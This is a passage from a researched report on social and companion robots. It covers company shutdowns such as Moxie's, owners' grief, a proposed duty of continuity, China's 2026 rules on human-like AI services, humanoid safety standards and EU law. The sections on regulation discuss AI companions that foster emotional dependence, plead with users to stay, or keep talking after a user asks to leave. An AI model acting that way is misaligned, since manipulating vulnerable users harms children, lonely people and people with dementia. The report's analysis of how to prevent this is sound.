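A solvent company can do more. When Amazon ended service for its wheeled robot Astro in 2024, it refunded the $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit, according to Popular Science.

Owners of Sony's first robot dogs had another advantage because an AIBO could run without the company. Sony discontinued the line in 2006 and later stopped supporting it. *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (Kamino, Šabanović and Jung) describes A-FUN, a firm founded by a former Sony engineer, which has repaired old AIBOs since 2014. Sony no longer makes the parts, so A-FUN takes them from robots that other owners donate, and needs five or six donated robots to refurbish one dog. A Buddhist priest first holds a funeral for the donated robots. Before this service existed, many owners had thrown away their broken AIBOs because they thought nobody would ever repair them.

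Robot makers have continued to fail. Aldebaran, the French maker of Nao and Pepper, went into liquidation in June 2025, and a Chinese company bought its main assets the next month. A Nao can run a stored exercise script on its own, so a nursing home could keep using one until it broke. iRobot, the appliance company that makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy that December. Fortune (2025) had reported in March that the company had cut its workforce by half and that its quarterly sales had fallen 44%. A Roomba that loses its app can still clean when someone presses the button.

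### How people respond to losing a robot

Little research exists on children who have lost a robot, and most of it is indirect. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to Moxie's shutdown and asked who was responsible. The adults most often named the company, but they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. Democrats tended to stress the company's failures, while Republicans tended to stress the parents' judgement. Similar numbers supported and opposed requiring the service to continue, and many were unsure.

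This is evidence about public opinion rather than grief. The participants were not from affected families, and the researchers picked four clips that showed distress. Parents are also more likely to post a video of a sobbing child than of one who isn't upset. Tens of thousands of American families had used Moxie, and nobody seems to have measured how many of their children were upset, or for how long.

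In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied what Embodied told its customers and how users reacted online. They found that the company had left parents to handle the emotional and technical work of Moxie's shutdown. The study is better evidence about the company's conduct than about the children, because the company's messages are on record.

Studies of adults suggest that the sadness is real but differs from grief for a person. Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020), in *Death of a Robot*, analysed tweets about robots that had stopped operating. People mourned the robots in much the same language they use for living things, often calling the Mars rover Opportunity "you", "she" or "he", but kept "R.I.P." almost entirely for humans and animals. The way a robot stops also affects how people react. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw social meaning even in an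 industrial robot's movement as it switched off, and a badly designed movement could make them think of death. The experiment recorded only immediate reactions.

Kamino and colleagues interviewed 13 owners of Japanese companion robots, aged 31 to 76. One had chosen a robot dog because she feared losing a real one, and now feared that Sony would stop supporting it. Another couple had inherited an aibo, the newer version of Sony's dog. It kept mistaking the husband for his dead mother and searching for her, so they erased its memory. The wife worried about what would happen to the dog after she died, then laughed and admitted that she turned it on and off whenever it suited her.

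Yang and colleagues also cite a four-year study of 19 families with a robot that read to children. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. Unlike Moxie's owners, those families could decide when to stop using the robot.

### The argument for a duty of continuity

If the maker of a vacuum cleaner fails, the owner can buy another brand, but a child who has spent two years telling Moxie about school can't replace that history with a competitor's robot. Embodied deliberately encouraged the child's attachment, and it knew far more than the parents did about its finances and how much of the robot would work without its servers. The child stood to lose the most and had not agreed to any terms of service.

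People who invite others to depend on them are free to leave, but they often owe those others a proper ending. A therapist may retire, for example, but should warn patients and help them find someone else. Moxie was not a therapist, but its chief executive compared its price with the cost of therapy, so the company had little reason to object to the comparison. A maker that invites attachment therefore has a duty of continuity. It must take reasonable steps to prevent a sudden end and to preserve what it can, though it need not keep the robot running for ever.

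Appliance makers have this duty to a lesser degree, because people also rely on their products. Reliance can create a strong duty even without affection. Popular Science describes a woman with epilepsy whose experimental brain implant had reportedly stopped her seizures. Surgeons removed it after the maker ran out of funding. Users who are attached to a product suffer an additional loss that a refund can't make up for.

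Some companies owe their users more because of what they promise. A representative of Groove X, which makes the companion robot LOVOT, told Kamino and colleagues that the company was committed to making LOVOT's life "last forever". Groove X can move a robot's software into a new body when the old one is beyond repair, but only while the company is in business.

### Preparing before the first sale

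| Measure | What Moxie's owners got | What a prepared maker could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation | No interactive functions offline | Stories, games and simple speech without a server |
| Released code | OpenMoxie, shortly before the servers closed | A tested installer, ready from the start |
| Reserve | No money for refunds or support staff | Funds in trust for the last months of service |
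| Notice | "Within days", though the servers ran longer | A minimum period, stated at purchase |
| Farewell | A letter from a fictional laboratory | A tested script, on a day the family chooses |

Local operation is the most valuable of these because it needs no outside help once the company has gone. Yang and colleagues suggest three levels: full service online, a reduced version on the home network, and basic functions on the robot alone. In 2024, a group of consumer organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to look into products that depend on outside software. They wanted guaranteed support periods and devices that still work when the internet fails. Popular Science called the second demand hard or impossible to meet for a robot like Moxie. That was reasonable for open-ended conversation at the time, but small language models have improved a great deal since, and telling a bedtime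 story doesn't require one.

Releasing the code also carries risks. Pirjanian told IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that he did not want people "haphazardly putting content on the robot", because it was meant to help children develop. OpenMoxie lets people do this, and Embodied no longer issues security updates. A maker should therefore release the code with its content filters switched on and without any recordings of children.

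Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* proposes that sellers disclose from the first day how far a robot depends on the cloud, and that they use escrow, in which a third party holds something until an agreed event occurs. The third party could hold both the robot's code and the money to keep it running. At a hypothetical $3 a month per robot for servers and basic support, six months would cost $18, or about 2% of Moxie's final price. Whatever the real figure, a reserve for a fixed period would cost much less than a promise of service for life.

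Designers can also prepare users for a farewell long before it happens. Pataranutaporn (2026) sketches an AI companion in the form of a cloud with a built-in life cycle, so users know from the start that it will end. A children's robot could likewise have a final mission after a year or two, in which it finishes learning from the child, its mentor. Parents could then keep the robot for games or give it away.

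### Objections

Extra duties may deter small firms, which make many of the more inventive robots. A reserve ties up money that a start-up needs for engineers, and building robots that can run locally takes time. The duty should depend on what the company encourages users to expect. A firm that sells fifty experimental robots to adult hobbyists, and tells them that the servers may close next year, owes them little more than honesty. But a company should not sell a child a robot friend that is "always there" unless it can afford to give six months' notice before closing.

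Charging owners more to keep the robot running, as some of Yang and colleagues' participants suggested, is a less attractive solution. Some Moxie parents offered to pay far higher subscription fees than Embodied had considered, and they may have thought it worth the money. But a company that encourages a child's attachment and then charges the parents to preserve it has a great deal of power over them.

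A bankrupt company can't meet obligations that cost money, and its managers may not be free to give away code that creditors could sell. This is a good reason not to blame Embodied's staff for failing to pay refunds in December 2024, but it doesn't excuse the company's lack of preparation in the four years before. The escrow agreement has to bind the company while it is still solvent. It must include a licence that takes effect when the servers stop, and money that creditors can't reach.

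One parent in Yang and colleagues' survey compared Moxie to a pet and said that parents should help children with their grief. Children do outlive pets and lose toys, and a company does not have to prevent all sadness. But a pet's death does not depend on its breeder's funding, and a teddy bear still works after the toy company closes. Moxie's shutdown resulted from choices about design and finance, and the company could have made others.

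Other participants thought the attachment itself was unhealthy and that children should spend their time with people. If they are right, continuing the service indefinitely would do harm, but ending it within days might too. The robot could instead shorten its sessions over several months and encourage the child to try with a classmate what they had practised with the robot. A parent who thinks their child should stop using the robot should be able to start that process while the company is still in business.

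## Chinese rules and international standards: which duties have become binding

A company that shut down a service like Moxie's in China today would have to tell users beforehand or, if it couldn't, publish a notice promptly. Most of the duties in the earlier cases are still only moral, but China and the European Union have recently made some of them law. Engineers are also writing technical standards, which are agreed requirements for a product. Companies can usually choose whether to follow them, although China makes some of its standards mandatory.

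### China's rules on human-like interaction

Five Chinese government agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. Providers have four main duties:

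- *Disclosure.* They must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show prominent reminders that the content comes from an AI to anyone who seems to be growing dependent.
- *Dependence.* They may not pander to users in ways that create emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation.
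- *Minors.* They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. A special mode for minors must let parents limit time and spending, block characters and see an overview of use.
- *Emergencies.* If a user shows extreme distress, the service must respond calmly and encourage the user to seek help. If life or health is clearly at risk, or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

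The rule on leaving may apply to the care home robot that says "I'll miss you" as a woman gets up. If she has told it to stop, a plea to stay would probably break the rule. If she only walks away, she has made no request, so a regulator would have to show that such lines encourage dependence.

The rules protect people with dementia less, since they may soon forget any reminder. Providers must give older users guidance and prominent risk warnings, but the ban on virtual relatives covers only minors. A company may therefore offer a widow with dementia an AI that plays her son, if it meets its other duties.

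Providers also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. In a law firm's commentary, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect this requirement to force changes at companies that train on users' data unless the users opt out. The requirement would also conflict with 1X's "social contract", which ties the NEO's help to buyers letting the company train on their data.

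The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine for violations that harm someone's life or health at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), one and a half times the price of a NEO. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat to a firm that depends on subscriptions.

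### Whether the rules reach physical robots

The final text does not mention robots. It regulates services, and it lists text, images, sound and video as examples of how a provider might deliver them. The December 2025 draft covered "products or services", but the agencies removed "products", so a robot maker could argue that they meant to leave hardware out.

The rules are more naturally read as applying to the conversation, whatever device it takes place on. A company that offers continuing emotional support through a phone app would be unlikely to avoid them by putting the same software into a plush toy. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* treats AI toys and companion robots as covered. 段 and colleagues advise companies to ask separately whether a product offers continuing emotional interaction, presents a recognisable character, and moves about in physical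 space. A care robot with a realistic face might do all three and fall under several sets of rules.

On this reading, the rules would cover a robot like Moxie, even if its maker called it a tutor, because the exemption for education does not extend to emotional interaction. They would not cover Paro, because it imitates a seal. Nor would they cover a lifting robot that only announces its movements. The NEO is harder to classify because it chats and remembers conversations but is mainly for housework.

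It is also unclear who the provider is when one company builds the robot and another supplies its language model. The legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for leaving the key concepts and the regulated parties vague. They propose setting separate duties for direct and indirect providers and considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. The second proposal would help protect people with dementia, since an age limit is a poor way to identify them.

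Separate Chinese rules, in force since April, require ethics reviews of AI projects. 段 and colleagues think that companion robots may need an additional review by outside experts because they affect people's emotions. That review would take place during design, when changes are cheapest.

### From Shanghai's guidelines to a mandatory standard

Chinese efforts to govern humanoids specifically began with voluntary guidelines, which companies could ignore without penalty. Industry bodies in Shanghai published them in July 2024 at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. These bodies called on makers to protect human safety and dignity, set up systems for risk warnings and emergencies, and train users in lawful and ethical use.

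The issue became more urgent on 30 June 2026, when UBTech launched the U1, a line of life-sized humanoids with realistic faces. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the cheapest version cost 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), and the company took more than 13,361 pre-orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025. UBTech describes the robots as emotional companions and "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026) reports that UBTech restricts them to adults.

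Four days after the launch, two Chinese industry organisations issued an initiative calling for clear ethical limits on companion humanoids, but it was voluntary, like the Shanghai guidelines. Some competitors were also uneasy. In *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, Hu (2026) quotes the head of another humanoid maker on how complicated the ethics of adult companionship can become for such firms.

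On 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. Xinhua (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, lists what it would require:

- The robot would continually indicate that it is a robot while switched on.
- Users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch.
- It would ask for active confirmation before intimate physical contact.
- It could not encourage emotional dependence, and the standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship.
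- It would protect private situations automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data on time.
- Each robot would have a unique identifier that nobody could alter.

This standard would clearly apply to physical robots, but it isn't in force, and the ministry has not yet published a full text. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls the proposals "draft rules", but the public consultation, from 3 to 9 December, concerns the plan to write the standard. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. These companies know the technology well, but UBTech will help decide how much companionship is excessive while it sells the U1.

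The one-touch switch is a good idea for a user who can decide to press it. In a care home lounge, though, one resident pressing it would change the robot for everyone, and the resident most attached to the robot may be the least likely to press it. Designers would also have to decide what the robot can still do once the switch has turned off its emotional mode. It should still be able to notice that a person is frightened.

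### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

The other eight proposed Chinese standards include one on mechanical safety, which will have to address what happens when a two-legged robot loses power. When something goes wrong with an industrial arm, the usual remedy is to cut its power, and brakes then lock its joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power makes it fall.

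A simple model of a falling robot treats it as a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the ankle. If the robot starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after *t* seconds is approximately θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ). Here τ = √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height of the centre of mass above the ankle and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. If *h* is 90 centimetres, τ is about 0.3 seconds and a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds, which gives a person beside the robot little time to move.

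Engineers therefore distinguish between a Category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, and a Category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control before removing power. Agility Robotics added a Category 1 stop to an earlier version of its warehouse humanoid, Digit, along with a dedicated safety controller and an emergency stop button on the robot. A controlled stop depends on working computers and motors, so it may be impossible if a motor breaks or the battery dies.

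Other designs reduce the damage from a fall or prevent the fall. The NEO is light and soft. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power, but cannot climb stairs. Many warehouses use barriers to keep people away from the robots, which would defeat the purpose of a home robot.

### The robot that kneels

Agility's newest model, Digit 5, can work without a fence. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a company video from September in which a person comes round a corner and the robot drops to its knees. Its sensors scan continuously for people, and depending on what they detect, the robot steers around the person, stands still or lowers itself. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which means the robot must recognise a human and then power down enough of itself to pose no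 danger.

Kneeling helps because the robot has a shorter distance to fall and rests on a larger area. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass would drop 80 centimetres in a fall from standing, but only 35 from kneeling. The fall from kneeling would release about 205 joules, compared with about 470 from standing.

But the manoeuvre takes time. If the robot needed two seconds to detect a person and kneel, and the person was walking at 1.6 metres a second, it would have to begin when they were 3.2 metres away. These figures are illustrative, but a method that suits a warehouse aisle may not suit a flat, because a home robot that knelt whenever someone came within three metres would spend most of the day kneeling. It also couldn't kneel safely while carrying a pan of soup, let alone a resident.

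The headline also shows how readily people see feelings in a humanoid's posture. Agility designed the robot to kneel to bring its weight closer to the ground, and the article described this as fear. Warehouse workers may find this funny, but a child at home might think she had frightened the robot, or run at it again to make it kneel. Designers of home robots would therefore need to test how people interpret a safe stop as well as whether it works.

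The public evidence for Digit 5 comes mainly from the company. Koetsier (2026) warns in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot handles the rare and confusing situations that determine whether it is safe.

### The status of the safety standards

ISO, the international standards body, is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is likely in 2028. By June 2026 the new standard had reached the committee draft stage,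 when experts from member countries comment on the text.

Even when finished, the standard won't cover robots in homes. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator entirely controls. A NEO that an operator was steering through a bedroom would be outside the standard on both grounds.

For home robots, ISO refers makers to ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that carry people, and physical assistants, including exoskeletons like HAL. It deals mainly with physical hazards. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook three risks of humanoids: active balance, emotional influence and users without training. All three apply to a two-legged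 companion robot in the home.

The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, goes furthest on emotional influence. Under it, engineers treat ethical hazards, such as deception, excessive attachment or loss of privacy, much as they treat physical ones. They list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, and then reduce it. This gives them a familiar procedure for values they otherwise struggle to specify. But BS 8611 is only guidance, and companies can't be certified against it. If a company rates the risk of emotional attachment as low, little in the standard would stop the product.

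### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to take account of the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as the danger of being hit by it. A machine designed to change its own behaviour must also respond to people appropriately and make its planned actions clear to them. ISO 25785-1 may become important in the EU because DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard. If the European Commission formally recognises it, makers who follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

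The regulation excludes most electrical household appliances, which other European product safety laws cover. The answer to Breazeal's question of whether a robot is a friend or an appliance could therefore have legal consequences. A company might tell regulators that its humanoid is an appliance while marketing it to customers as a companion.

The EU AI Act applies to the software in either case. Its bans on manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Such a person may recognise a plastic humanoid as an AI system, but someone with dementia may not. Under the act's preamble, providers should consider the vulnerable groups a system is meant to serve, so the maker of a care robot should not rely on the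 exception.

The ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age or disability, but only where they distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This excludes most of what worried critics of companion robots. The ban would surely cover a robot that persuaded a confused man to give away his savings, but probably not one that made a woman feel guilty about going to lunch, even if she went less often for years.

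### The duties compared

The table compares duties from the earlier cases with these texts. "Absent" means that none of the texts has a specific rule on that duty, though general privacy, consumer and contract law may still apply.

| Duty | China | European Union | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is a machine | Binding for companion services | Binding unless obvious | Voluntary |
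| Avoid creating emotional dependence | Binding for companion services | Binding only against seriously harmful manipulation | Voluntary |
| Match appearance to ability | Absent | Absent | Voluntary |
| Reveal when a remote operator is in control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Give people someone to complain to | Binding for companion services | Maker's contact details binding for machinery | Voluntary |
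| Ask before touching | Planned, for intimate contact | Absent | Absent |
| Share a robot fairly among residents | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Stop safely near people | Planned | Binding in general terms for machinery | Voluntary for care robots; in draft for balancing industrial robots |
| Reassess after major changes | Binding for companion services | Binding for some changes to machinery | Voluntary |
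| Warn users before closing | Binding, with no minimum notice | Absent | Absent |

China's binding rules mostly concern what an AI companion says, while Europe's cover disclosure and the robot's body. Both jurisdictions require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and not a human, but there is a gap on remote operators. If a 1X employee is steering a NEO robot in someone's house, a guest there needs to know that a human is controlling it.

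The rules and standards also omit the duties to people who share a robot. Chinese providers must accept complaints from the public as well as from users, which gives bystanders some standing. But no text requires a nursing home's robot to record who waited longest for a lift, or guarantees a human carer to a resident who refuses the robot.

### What researchers have studied

Research has a similar imbalance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 on physical safety, cybersecurity, standards, and ethical and social questions. Most dealt with physical safety, such as collision avoidance, flexible joints, and keeping control after a fault or fall. The other three areas received less attention, and the standards lagged behind the technology.

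Paper counts show only roughly which topics are neglected. Sárosi looked for engineering work, so the review probably missed much of the philosophy and psychology of companion robots. Physical injuries such as a broken wrist may also deserve more study than a robot's misleading greeting. Still, the pattern matches Cheon and Su's interviews with humanoid pioneers. It also helps to explain why a detailed standard is being developed for the duty to stop safely, while there is no agreed way to measure excessive companionship.

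### Investigating accidents

A binding duty has little effect if nobody can show that a company broke it. The British roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues have proposed investigating social robot accidents as rigorously as aviation accidents. Each robot would carry an "ethical black box", a recorder that stores its sensor data, decisions and motor actions, with the time of each. After an accident, investigators would compare the record with the scene and with witnesses' accounts. They would aim to prevent a repetition and leave blame to the courts.

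Suppose an elderly woman falls while her humanoid robot is bringing her tablets. The robot may have knocked her over, which would suggest a fault in its movement or vision. Or she may have tripped while reaching for it because she thought it would catch her, which would suggest that its appearance misled her. A recorder could show whether the robot touched her and how far away it was, but investigators would have to interview her to learn what she expected it to do. If she has dementia, they may have to ask relatives how she usually treated the robot.

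Parts of this system already exist or are planned. The nine mandatory standards planned in China include one on data recording, and the identifiers are meant to let investigators trace an incident to whoever is responsible. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a registry that can already give each robot an identity from development to recycling. In Europe, the new product liability rules will let courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. Investigators still need an independent body with the power to obtain the recordings and publish its findings.

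A recorder in a bedroom creates a privacy problem. To limit it, the robot could overwrite its data every few minutes and save them only after a fall, a collision or a press of the emergency button. That would work for sudden accidents but not for dependence, which develops over months without any single event to trigger a save. To detect dependence, investigators would need complaints from many households and anonymous totals, such as how often the robot keeps talking when people try to end a conversation.

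### Early rules or more evidence

The case for waiting is that regulators know little about companion humanoids. Trials of Paro found small effects, few studies have followed people who live with talking robots, and the first U1s were not due to reach buyers until September 2026. Rules written now may suit today's products and obstruct better ones. Small firms would find compliance harder than the large firms that help write the standards would. A vague limit on "excessive" companionship could lead cautious companies to remove harmless warmth that lonely people enjoy.

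Early rules may also impose values that designers should question. 辛艳艳 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares an earlier draft of China's rules with laws in New York and California. The American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and step in mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China has designers build values into the system. Governments therefore now disagree about whether artefacts are neutral. But the Measures also require training data to conform to "socialist core values" and forbid content that opposes them. A rule that makes designers embed values can therefore protect lonely users while also restricting what their companions may tell them about politics.

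The case for acting early is that some design choices are hard to reverse. A company can't easily add a physical camera switch, a recorder or brakes to robots it has already sold, and shipments are growing so fast that each year of delay puts many more robots without these features into use. If regulators wait for evidence of harm, the first people harmed will include children and bystanders who never agreed to the risk.

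Waiting also produces evidence only if someone collects it. Without recorders, incident reports and access for researchers, a few years without reported harm could mean that the robots were safe or that nobody looked. Governments should therefore start with rules that help detect harm and place little burden on companies if the fears prove exaggerated. A company loses little by disclosing a remote operator, making its robots stop when asked, recording falls or giving notice before it closes.

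Limits on affection need more caution because they could take away something people value. Regulators could begin with children and people with dementia, define the forbidden conduct narrowly, and set a date for reviewing the evidence. A ban on being too companionable is hard to understand and test, unlike a ban on pleading with a user who has said goodbye, so the drafters of China's standard will have to define it in terms an engineer can measure.
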